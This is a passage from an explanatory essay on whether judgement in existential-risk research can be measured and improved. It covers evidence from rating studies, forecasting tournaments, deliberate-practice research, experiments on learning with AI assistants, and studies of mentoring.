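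But the formula gives the same results when *p* is 0.2 or 0.38. Two researchers who choose the *worse* proposal four times out of five also agree 68 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from the agreement rate whether researchers are choosing well or badly. Experienced people seem unlikely to do worse than a coin toss, but they might if they shared a mistaken idea of what matters. They may also make the same mistakes because they read the same papers and talk to the same people. The ten raters came from only two organisations, MATS and a research centre called Constellation, and all of them had instructions to judge as a mentor in Anthropic's fellowship would.

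The researchers who rated the proposals may have rewarded something other than importance. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which would matter more for making AI safe. The raters' preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' ratings of novelty, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the models' ratings of importance. If the models were right about importance, the raters paid too little attention to it, but the models may have judged it badly.

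That is plausible, because the models did poorly on the main test. Of the 19 the team tried, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers' answers 60 per cent of the time. The others scored between 41 and 59 per cent, and the team could not distinguish those scores from chance with so few pairs. Claude Opus 5, a newer model from the same company, scored 51 per cent. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason, which suggests that part of the difficulty was thinking the comparison through.

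One clear weakness was that the models kept considering how well a proposal answered the question, although their instructions were to ignore this because every proposal answered it well enough. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals written for different questions and 31 per cent on pairs written for the same question. There were only 18 same-question pairs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but five leading models scored an average of 17 points higher on them when the team hid the question.

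The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is evidence that models predict these researchers' preferences less well than other researchers do. It is weaker evidence that models have worse taste, because a model that correctly picked the projects that would succeed would be marked wrong every time the researchers preferred a project that would fail.

Baig and colleagues also tried a less formal test. In December 2025 they entered two AI-written proposals, picked from 40, in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team treats this as an anecdote, and attributes the 37th place partly to the model's ability and partly to how little a reviewer can find out in half an hour or less.

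### Scoring people on one another's judgements

If agreement can come from shared mistakes, it might help to give people a reason to aim for the truth. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which is meant to do this by scoring forecasters on one another's judgements.

Suppose an organiser randomly assigns ten people with strong forecasting records to two teams of five, which may not communicate. She asks each person to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and to predict the other team's median estimate. Team B's estimates are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 per cent, so their median is 3. On Team A, Ana predicted 4 and Ben predicted 12. The organiser can give them their scores the same evening instead of waiting until 2050. If she squares the errors, as many scoring rules do, Ana's penalty is 1 and Ben's is 81.

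Ana can't ask Team B what they think. If she expects them to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to study the evidence and work out what careful people would conclude from it. Trying to win would then involve much the same work as trying to find the answer.

Other strategies could also win. If everyone expected everyone else to write 50 per cent without reading the question, writing 50 per cent would be the best move. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make lazy guessing and collusion impractical or unattractive, so that honest effort is the only equilibrium.

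Ben's case is harder. Suppose he works on pandemics, knows about a development that the others have missed, and is right that the chance is 12 per cent. He loses points if he assumes that Team B knows about the development too. To score well, he must predict what less informed people will conclude. Original research often consists of seeing what other capable people have missed, and reciprocal scoring gives no credit for that.

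Karger and colleagues call real outcomes the gold standard and predictions of other people's judgements a silver standard, to be trusted only where it can be shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict real events. They suggest "shadowing", or pairing each long-range question with a reciprocal one, as in the example. They would also use reciprocal questions for judgements that no event will settle, such as which questions are worth asking or which explanations are most insightful.

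In principle, then, two groups of researchers could practise their research taste by predicting each other's rankings of proposals. But this requires some shared judgement about which proposals are good. If researchers' rankings agree as rarely as the first ratings in Anthropic's study did, even someone with excellent judgement would find it hard to score well.

The direct evidence is promising but limited. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), an independent review, describes two studies that Karger and others published in 2021. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer with no scoring, scoring against real outcomes, or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring made answers significantly more accurate than no scoring did. It was slightly but not significantly less accurate than scoring against outcomes, and people spent as much time and consulted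 as many sources under both. The review notes that the set-up was closer to scoring people against a substitute for the outcome than to having two groups predict each other. In the second study, the researchers asked about outcomes that nobody could observe, so they demonstrated how to use the method but did not test its accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, tried these ideas on existential risk in a tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They also predicted one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the hope was that the experts' knowledge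 and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to the same good estimates.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. For a global catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, the figures were 20 and 9 per cent. The groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to do so for the others, so their estimates may reflect a general outlook as well as the evidence about each hazard.

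Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the answers would come too late to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

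Some participants had simpler explanations for why written debate of this kind changed few minds in the tournament. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also said his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. Better conversations might therefore have changed more minds.

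The gap between the groups also does not necessarily show how expertise affects a person's estimate. A commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Another commenter, quoting the full report, wrote that about 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months forecasting it.

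The estimates may also depend on how the question was worded. In the institute's survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the sixfold gap between the two groups' estimates.

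When the first 38 questions resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. Accuracy on these questions therefore distinguished serious forecasters from the general public but did not show which group of serious forecasters to believe.

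Which group was more accurate depended on the field. On four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields, which made their forecasts better than the superforecasters' on AI and worse on hydrogen. A short record in one field can therefore mislead anyone trying to identify good judgement.

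Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual ones. The median is useful to someone who needs an estimate, but it doesn't show a newcomer whose reasoning to imitate.

The tournament also gave early evidence that the silver standard may not pick out the same people as the gold one. The participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The most accurate short-run forecasters did not tend towards higher or lower estimates, so an organiser who relied on reciprocal scores would have favoured the less worried forecasters without any support from the short-run results. The weakness of the short-run test may explain the difference. But people often guess others' opinions from their own, which gives an advantage to those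 whose opinions are close to the median. If that happened here, the reciprocal scores partly measured how typical a person's views were.

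## Can the ability be improved by deliberate practice?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced the idea of deliberate practice in 1993 to explain why some musicians become much better than others. A learner practises deliberately when she works on a task that targets a particular weakness, finds out promptly what she got wrong, and tries again. The task has to suit what she already knows. The concentration required is so tiring that she can practise this way for only a limited time each day. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses her errors and decides what she should practise next.

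Doing a job is a poor substitute for deliberate practice. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter might face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test his particular weakness, while in three hours with a practice pitcher he could face several hundred. Researchers spend nearly all their time doing the job rather than practicing. Someone who is bad at choosing research questions may choose only two or three a year, and she has often made the next choice before she learns how the last one turned out.

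Ericsson's group asked violinists to estimate how much they had practised. By age 20, the best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. The group concluded that practice could largely account for differences in skill, and rejected any important role for innate ability, except for height and body size in some sports.

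### How much does practice explain?

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) tested this claim by combining 88 studies of 11,135 people. Those who had practised more tended to perform better, but the correlation averaged only 0.35, so practice statistically explained 12 per cent of the variation in performance (0.35 squared). The share was highest in games (26 per cent), followed by music (21) and sports (18). It was only 4 per cent in education and under 1 per cent in the professions.

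Practice also explained more of the variation in performance when the task was predictable: 24 per cent in activities like running, 12 per cent in those like fencing, and 4 per cent in those like handling an aircraft emergency. Research on existential risk is much more like handling an emergency than like running. The 4 per cent figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, so a person whose practice hours are one standard deviation above average would be expected to perform only about a fifth of a standard deviation above average.

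The figure for professions is less discouraging than it looks, because it rests on seven results from 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, none of whom were researchers.

The share of variation explained is also a poor guide to how much practice would help any one person. If every member of an orchestra had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none of them could play without it. But the correlations may exaggerate the benefit, because people tend to give up things they do badly. Faulty memories may also inflate the correlations, since practice explained 20 per cent of the variation when researchers interviewed people about their past, but 5 per cent when people or computers logged the hours at the time. Macnamara left out experiments that trained some people and compared them with others,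 which would have tested the effect of practice more directly.

*Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) defends the original definition of deliberate practice, which came from music academies where master teachers instruct each student individually. This strict definition makes the theory easier to defend but harder to apply to research on existential risk, because music teachers have had centuries to learn which exercises work, while systematic research on existential risk is about 25 years old.

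### Which parts of research can people practise?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, while people who pick individual shares mostly don't. Confidence is not evidence of skill, since people who pick shares may feel as sure as fire commanders do.

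Intuition about single experiments comes closest to meeting these conditions, especially if the researcher writes down a prediction before each one.

People can practise suspicion by looking for a mistake that someone has planted. An instructor could take a sound estimate of crop losses after a nuclear war, count one country's harvest twice, and ask a student to find the fault. The student learns within an hour whether she succeeded. But instructors can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know about, and the most dangerous errors may be ones that nobody in the field knows to look for.

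Communication is easier to practise than most researchers' habits suggest. A writer can ask a reader to put the report away and write down its main claim, then compare the answer with what she meant. She can also look through an editor's changes for a recurring fault, instead of accepting them one at a time, though neither exercise checks whether her claim is true.

Turning a vague question into a manageable one only partly meets the conditions for deliberate practice. A colleague can tell a researcher straight away whether the new question is clear enough to start on, but the researcher may need the whole project to discover that it is no longer relevant to the original one.

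The strategic picture meets neither condition, because there are no past existential catastrophes to learn the cues from. A researcher with a strong intuition that engineered pandemics are more dangerous than AI may be right, but she can't ask others to trust it as they would a fire commander's.

### Forecasting training and the problem of transfer

The best experimental evidence that training helps comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project competed in tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, and it randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a training course. The course took less than an hour. It taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened and averaging several estimates. In each of the four years, trained forecasters had error scores 6 to 11 per cent lower than untrained ones. (The scores average the squared gap between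 the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.)

This is a modest gain. Someone who gives a 70 per cent probability to an event that then happens has a squared error of 0.09, and she would have had to say about 71.5 per cent to cut it by a tenth. Still, few other hour-long activities have been shown to improve judgement, and a newcomer could fit such a course into her first week.

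The course's effect on judgements about existential risk is less certain. The tournament questions mostly concerned political and economic events in the near future, and the 2022 tournament on existential risk could not establish whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Forecasting drills also supply the questions, so a person who answers fifty of them gets better at estimating but doesn't practise noticing when a decision in her own project calls for an estimate.

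People use a skill outside the setting in which they learned it, which psychologists call transfer, less often than teachers hope. In experiments around 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told students about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most students found it after a hint to use the story, but fewer than half did without the hint. Later reviews by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that training in chess, music or working memory improved unrelated abilities little or not at all when the comparison group had also done some activity.

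Some general rules carry over better to new kinds of problems. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett found that a short lesson on why small samples are unreliable improved people's reasoning about everyday problems, including kinds the lesson had not covered. Research taste is harder to sum up than a rule like this, which can be stated in a sentence and applies in the same way almost everywhere.

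### Puzzles and workshops

Raymond Arnold has tried to train general problem-solving, hoping to get more and better thinking about existential risk without needing more mentors. His *Rationality Research Report* describes six weeks of trying out exercises. A typical exercise takes about three hours and has a clear right answer, but the learner has to work out for herself how to approach it. She then applies the same habits to a real plan of her own. Arnold varies the subjects as much as possible so that people learn to handle unfamiliar problems in general. He has used physics puzzles, video games, science questions too hard for specialists from neighbouring sciences, and a small program in which people had to find a bug without running the code.

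He reports needing 40 hours over two weeks to become noticeably better at the physics puzzles, and says the practice was exhausting. He also ran a one-day workshop and held individual sessions with three participants in MATS, the mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. He had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone's research improved. He presents the work as exploratory and worries that he might teach to his own test. To prevent this, he proposes that other people write test questions in subjects he knows nothing about.

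Because the puzzles were so demanding, Arnold looked for a skill that people could learn in about a week, and settled on planning. The learner makes at least five plans for reaching a goal, looks for the assumptions behind each, estimates each plan's value, and gives up her favourite if another is far better. Weekly sessions would follow for six to twelve months to make the habit last. One reader objected that looking for plans a hundred times better than the usual one mostly wastes time, because so many people have already tried the alternatives. Arnold replied that the search is worthwhile for ambitious goals that have no established practice, which describes much existential risk research.

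Another reader doubted there was much general skill to learn. Breaking a skill into parts is useful in any field, but knowing which parts matter takes knowledge of the field, and he guessed that about 95 per cent of the method would be specific to that field. He conceded that general principles might prevent bad mistakes, but without producing great discoveries. Arnold thinks some skills, such as algebra, are useful in many more fields than others, though he too is unsure whether he can help the best researchers or only the weaker ones.

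A third reader passed on an argument from Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander that experiments underestimate transfer because volunteers learn the first problem only superficially. Economists, who know supply and demand thoroughly, notice it in many unfamiliar situations. If this is right, a newcomer may get more general benefit from mastering one subject than from trying puzzles in ten.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit organisation that teaches methods of reasoning, had already chosen to focus on general thinking skills. In 2016 it began to focus on the small number of people working on existential risk, aiming to improve how they think individually and together. A reader of the announcement pointed out that people get very little feedback on how well they think, and that they often suffer for disagreeing with their own group. Participants would face both obstacles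 again once a workshop ended.

Arnold recalls that CFAR's four-day workshops offered many techniques in the hope that each person would find one to three that helped. Some of its leaders wanted to teach rationality for its own sake but also hoped it would reduce existential risk. He thinks this worked badly because the staff asked people to discover their true goals while visibly hoping those goals would involve AI. But he credits CFAR with bringing together a large group of people who could think sanely about important topics, which he attributes to recruitment and culture rather than training. This is one observer's impression, and many of those people may have thought clearly before they arrived.

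### Predicting a mentor's ratings

Exercises that use research ideas from the learner's own field largely avoid the problem of transfer. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah suggests writing a list of ideas, asking a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. A mentor's rating is a less reliable guide to an idea's quality than a finished project, but it takes minutes instead of months.

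Checking her choices against a mentor's judgement can teach a learner more quickly than carrying out the ideas, even if the mentor is often wrong. Suppose she picks the better of two ideas 70 per cent of the time and wants to know whether she is doing better than chance. If she tested her choices by carrying out both ideas, she would need about 25 pairs for her record to be two standard errors above 50 per cent. At three pairs a year, that would take eight years. Suppose instead that she compares her choices with those of a mentor who picks the better idea 62 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers. They will agree on 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38, or about 55 per cent of pairs, and she will need roughly 430 pairs to distinguish this from chance. At ten pairs a week, that would take ten months. The calculation does not hold if she and the mentor share the same mistaken ideas.

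Suppose Leila studies how people would feed themselves after a nuclear war, and her mentor rates ten ideas. She learns more if she predicts the ratings before she sees them.

| Idea | Leila's prediction | Mentor's rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model climate, trade and politics after a nuclear war together | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Estimate the chance that nuclear winter causes extinction | 8 | 4 | +4 |
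| Develop a general theory of why civilisations collapse | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Rank every existential risk by the food it would destroy | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Find out how many days of grain one port city stores | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Ask soot modellers which measurement would change their minds | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Repeat a published harvest estimate with another crop model | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Compare how two countries rationed food in wartime | 5 | 6 | −1 |
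| Survey the public about nuclear winter | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Test whether seaweed grows well in dim light | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Leila's predictions are off by 2.9 points on average. Predicting 5 for every idea would have given an average error of only 1.6. She overestimated the first four ideas, which are all very broad, by an average of 4.25 points, and underestimated the next three, which are small and need few resources, by an average of 3.3. Her predictions are only 0.7 points too high overall, so general optimism isn't the main problem.

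Leila asks her mentor about the largest gaps. Suppose he says he couldn't see what she would do in the first month of any of the broad ideas. She now has a specific weakness to work on. She can rewrite each broad idea to begin with something she could finish in a month, predict the new ratings and see whether the gap shrinks. She found the pattern in only ten numbers, so it might be chance. She could test that with a fresh list of ideas.

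Leila should also write down her own score for each idea. Otherwise, her predictions could improve simply because she is adopting her mentor's prejudices. If she gives the theory of collapse an 8 and correctly predicts that he will give it a 3, she has understood him and still disagrees, and she may be right.

Some researchers distrust mentors' verdicts. In a reply that Olah collected, Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, while much of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

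A prediction log extends the exercise to choices that no mentor sees. Before each experiment or decision, the researcher writes down what she expects and why, and later checks what she missed. Arnold found this hard because the important predictions were difficult to phrase and making them interrupted his thinking. He started writing "PROMISING" beside new insights and returning to them later. If a researcher marks 20 ideas this way and 4 still look good a month later, she has learned that her sense of what is promising is right about one time in five, at least by her own later judgement.

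Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try ideas the researcher has already had. This gives her real results without having to test the ideas herself. The sample is skewed, though, since she will mostly hear about ideas that somebody else liked enough to try and that worked well enough to publish.

### Proposing and breaking

The mentor may not know the answers to the largest questions either. Some AI safety researchers therefore practise by alternately proposing a solution and trying to break it. The learner writes a plausible story of how humanity could avoid a catastrophe from advanced AI, then adds detail until she finds how it fails. She repairs the proposal if she can, and otherwise starts a new one. Meanwhile, she sets aside what more experienced people believe, because the purpose is to build an inside view.

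For example, she might propose an AI system that only makes predictions and never acts, so that it has no reason to work against people. When she adds detail, she notices that a competitor could release, six months later, a system that does act, and that the safe system does nothing to prevent this. She changes the proposal so that the predictor warns of dangerous research programmes and advises on how to persuade people to stop them. Then she has to ask why a company with billions at stake would listen. After several proposals, she sees the same flaws recur and gets a sense of which parts of the problem are hard.

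The exercise would work for other hazards too. Someone who proposes testing sewage at airports for unknown viruses will soon have to say who would act on an alarm and how sure they would need to be before closing a border.

When an argument is tested only by another argument, a learner who finds no flaw can't tell whether the proposal is sound or she is bad at looking. Two people can estimate roughly how many flaws they have missed by examining the same proposal separately. Suppose one finds 8 flaws and the other finds 6, with 4 on both lists. The second person found half of the flaws that the first person found, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws. Since she found 6, there should be about 12 in total. Together they have found 10, so about 2 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard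 for everyone to see, and two people with the same training may well miss the same ones.

### Practising with AI assistance

A learner can now ask an AI model to find the flaws for her, or to run the experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this kind of help affects learning. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short coding tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a library (a collection of ready-made code) new to all of them. Both groups had instructions and could search the web, and the assistant could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

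The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17. If scores were normally distributed, the average member of the AI group would be below about three-quarters of the other group. The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. It did help people finish the second task, which everyone in the AI group completed and 4 of the 26 people in the other group did not.

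The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned by solving them. Researchers probably learn to suspect their own results in a similar way.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

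Larger experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which some people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. The second experiment was better controlled and analysed 585 people. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who never had it. The first experiment found a much larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules had probably removed more of the weaker participants from the group without AI.

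In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but again the participants chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers.

These were short sessions of coding and arithmetic that did not test research judgement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while data on how millions of people use AI do not show what they learn. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across the workforce. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with newer tools that do more of the work unprompted, but they did not test any.

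Someone learning to do research will probably learn more if she looks for the flaws in her proposal before asking an AI model for them. The model's list then shows her right away what she missed. If she asks the model first, she may end up with a better proposal but gets no practice in finding flaws. Delegating makes sense for skills she doesn't need to acquire. A governance researcher who wants a single chart, for example, loses little by having AI draw it. Delegating may even help a learner develop taste if it lets her run more experiments, provided that she still predicts the results and can tell when the code is wrong.

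Liu and colleagues contrast AI assistants, which almost never decline to help, with good mentors, who sometimes hold back an answer so the student has to find it. Neither experiment included a group that learned from a person, so the results don't show how much better a mentor would have done.

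## What does a mentor add?

Withholding an answer is only a small part of a mentor's work. Newcomers to existential risk research also hope a mentor will judge their ideas quickly, teach them ways of reasoning that people rarely write down, suggest a good first problem, and write a reference that helps them find a job. These benefits are worth separating, because a reference can greatly help someone's career without making her better at research.

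### Judgements, habits, problems and references

Suppose a large machine-learning experiment takes a month to set up and run. An experienced researcher can comment on ten ideas in an hour's conversation, or one every six minutes. A newcomer would then get a verdict on an idea about 7,000 times faster by asking than by experimenting.

That estimate counts nights and weekends. With 160 working hours in the month, the advantage falls to 1,600. The estimate also treats the mentor's opinion as a result. If he picks the better of two ideas 62 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a learner needs about 17 times as many comparisons from him as from actual results to find out whether her own choices beat chance. That reduces the advantage to a little over 90, which is still large. But a mentor may misjudge a whole class of ideas, and asking him about more of them won't reveal this.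 A conversation also can't produce an unexpected result.

Newcomers have the least reason to trust a mentor's judgement in areas where feedback is slowest, because mentors also needed feedback to develop that judgement and have had very little of it there. Yet these are the areas where newcomers need a mentor most. A governance researcher who would otherwise wait six years to see what officials do with a proposal saves far more time by asking a mentor than someone who could run a month-long experiment.

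Mentors also pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put in writing and which people mostly pick up by working together. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) lists choosing problems, framing questions, answering reviewers and presenting results as examples. A student who reads a finished paper on nuclear winter sees only the final argument. If she works beside the author, she also sees which approaches he dropped and why he distrusted a figure that looked fine to her. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that he worried about remote work because this kind of knowledge passes best face to face.

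Newcomers often get stuck trying to pick the perfect problem before they have done any research, and a mentor can prevent this by giving them a well-chosen first one. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests that such people start by helping with someone else's project. A mentor can also narrow a broad interest. Someone who wants to know whether testing sewage at airports would prevent a pandemic could easily lose a year to the question, but a mentor who knows the officials might start her on a few weeks' study of a single airport. The mentor eventually has to stop supplying problems, though, because she also needs to learn to choose them herself.

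A mentor can provide a reference, which matters in AI safety hiring. In its interviews with employers at the end of 2025, MATS found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate, or hearing about her from a trusted colleague with an established reputation. This counted for more than interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors call all their students brilliant. MATS therefore suggests that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each participant's research taste, speed, communication and independence. However, employers said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision.

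A mentor's reference can lead to a job in which a person learns a great deal, even though the reference itself teaches nothing. This makes research on mentoring harder to interpret, because it usually measures success by careers.

### Teaching or selection?

Successful mentors tend to have successful students, but they can also choose among more applicants. Any student success that comes from whom they accept, rather than from what they do for them, is a selection effect. Students also choose their mentors, and most of the American Nobel laureates interviewed by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had been quite selective about theirs. Many had worked under another laureate, and *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that this was generally before either had won the prize.

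Selection alone can explain why students with more productive supervisors do better. Among economics students at three Dutch universities, those whose supervisors published more were more likely to finish their doctorates. Van Ours and Ridder, in *Fast Track or Failure*, concluded that productive supervisors attracted and selected better students, and found no evidence that having an active researcher as supervisor helped in itself.

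The ideal test would assign students to mentors at random. The Nazi purge of German universities provided something close to it. The universities had 224 mathematics professors at the start of 1933, and by the end of 1934 the government had driven out 41, most of them Jewish. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used this difference to study 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938.

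He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. He then compared the change in students' later careers at departments whose quality fell with the change elsewhere. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract better students, and of changes that affected the whole country. The comparison assumes that the departments would otherwise have followed similar trends, and he reports several checks that support this.

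The table shows his estimates of what students gained when the average quality of their professors was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received any citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

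These effects are large, and selection is a much less plausible explanation for them than for the Dutch pattern, because the students did not decide which professors would leave. Van Ours and Ridder also studied a different outcome, whether students finished their theses. A supervisor may do little to help a student finish and still affect what she achieves afterwards.

But the estimates concern whole departments, and a strong department offers lectures, seminars and contacts as well as a supervisor. Times Higher Education reports that the students who suffered most had been supervised by highly cited professors, which suggests that the individual supervisor mattered. It also reports that having fewer professors per student could not explain the whole effect. However, a student whose supervisor fled abroad lost the supervisor's references as well as his teaching, and may have had to rescue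 a half-finished thesis. The dismissals are therefore good evidence that strong researchers help their students, but they don't show how much of that help is teaching.

A mentor's help seems to matter most early in a researcher's career. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the dismissals of science professors to study their colleagues and students. The quality of the local department mattered a great deal to doctoral students but had no effect on how much professors produced. Professors depended on good co-authors, who could work anywhere. A newcomer doesn't have that network yet, so she relies more on the people around her.

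Ma and colleagues studied more recent careers, those of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They identified mentors who later won a scientific prize and matched each one with mentors who had similar records up to the year of the prize, using 11 characteristics such as field, citations, university rank and number of students. They reasoned that mentors with equal reputations should attract equally able students, so if the future prizewinners' students did better, the likely reason was something those mentors knew how to do.

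The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After the team adjusted for other differences, such as how many co-authors the students had, the odds were 2.1 and 1.4 times as high. These adjustments may remove part of the mentor's effect, because they include the students' own citations, which a good mentor might increase.

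Matching on records doesn't rule out selection, though. A student choosing between two mentors can read their papers and talk to them, and the best students may recognise work that a prize committee will honour ten years later. The two groups of students found first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests that employers saw little difference between them. But for about a decade the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, with 28 citations a year against 37, and only later overtook the others. Perhaps their mentors had taught them to take on problems that take years to produce results, or perhaps patient students had sought out those mentors. A mentor who has become famous can also nominate former students for prizes.

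*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 researchers, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under one mentor for a doctorate and another afterwards. The study estimated how similar two researchers' work was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, and counted a trainee as continuing in academic research if she later trained at least one person. About 60 per cent never did. Those who continued tended to have had two mentors whose work differed, and to do work fairly similar to both. The second mentor's characteristics generally predicted whether a trainee continued better than the first's did.

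This is the weakest of the three studies at separating the effect of teaching from that of selection. Liénard and colleagues tested two alternative explanations, that successful trainees had moved to a more prestigious mentor or to a more thriving subfield, and found no support for either. But combining two different kinds of expertise takes ability, and the people who managed it might have succeeded under any mentor. By the study's measure of success, a scientist who left to run a government's pandemic programme would also count as a failure.

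The advice to find two very different mentors also carries a risk. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined the careers of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. But the more the supervisors' fields differed, the more likely their students were to train either many people or none. Someone who combines climate physics with the study of famine might see something that specialists in both fields miss, or might produce work that satisfies neither group.

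### Do mentors reject the best ideas?

Some researchers think that mentors do harm by talking students out of their most original work, as Szegedy complained of his own mentors. Sergey Gorbunov, another contributor to Olah's collection, advises junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, because established researchers have their own agendas and graduate school is the best time to fail. He adds that the same argument can be used against his own advice. Olah has seen a subtler version of the problem, in which students adapt their interests to what an adviser will accept. Their ideas become compromises, and they lose the chance to develop taste by following their own judgement.

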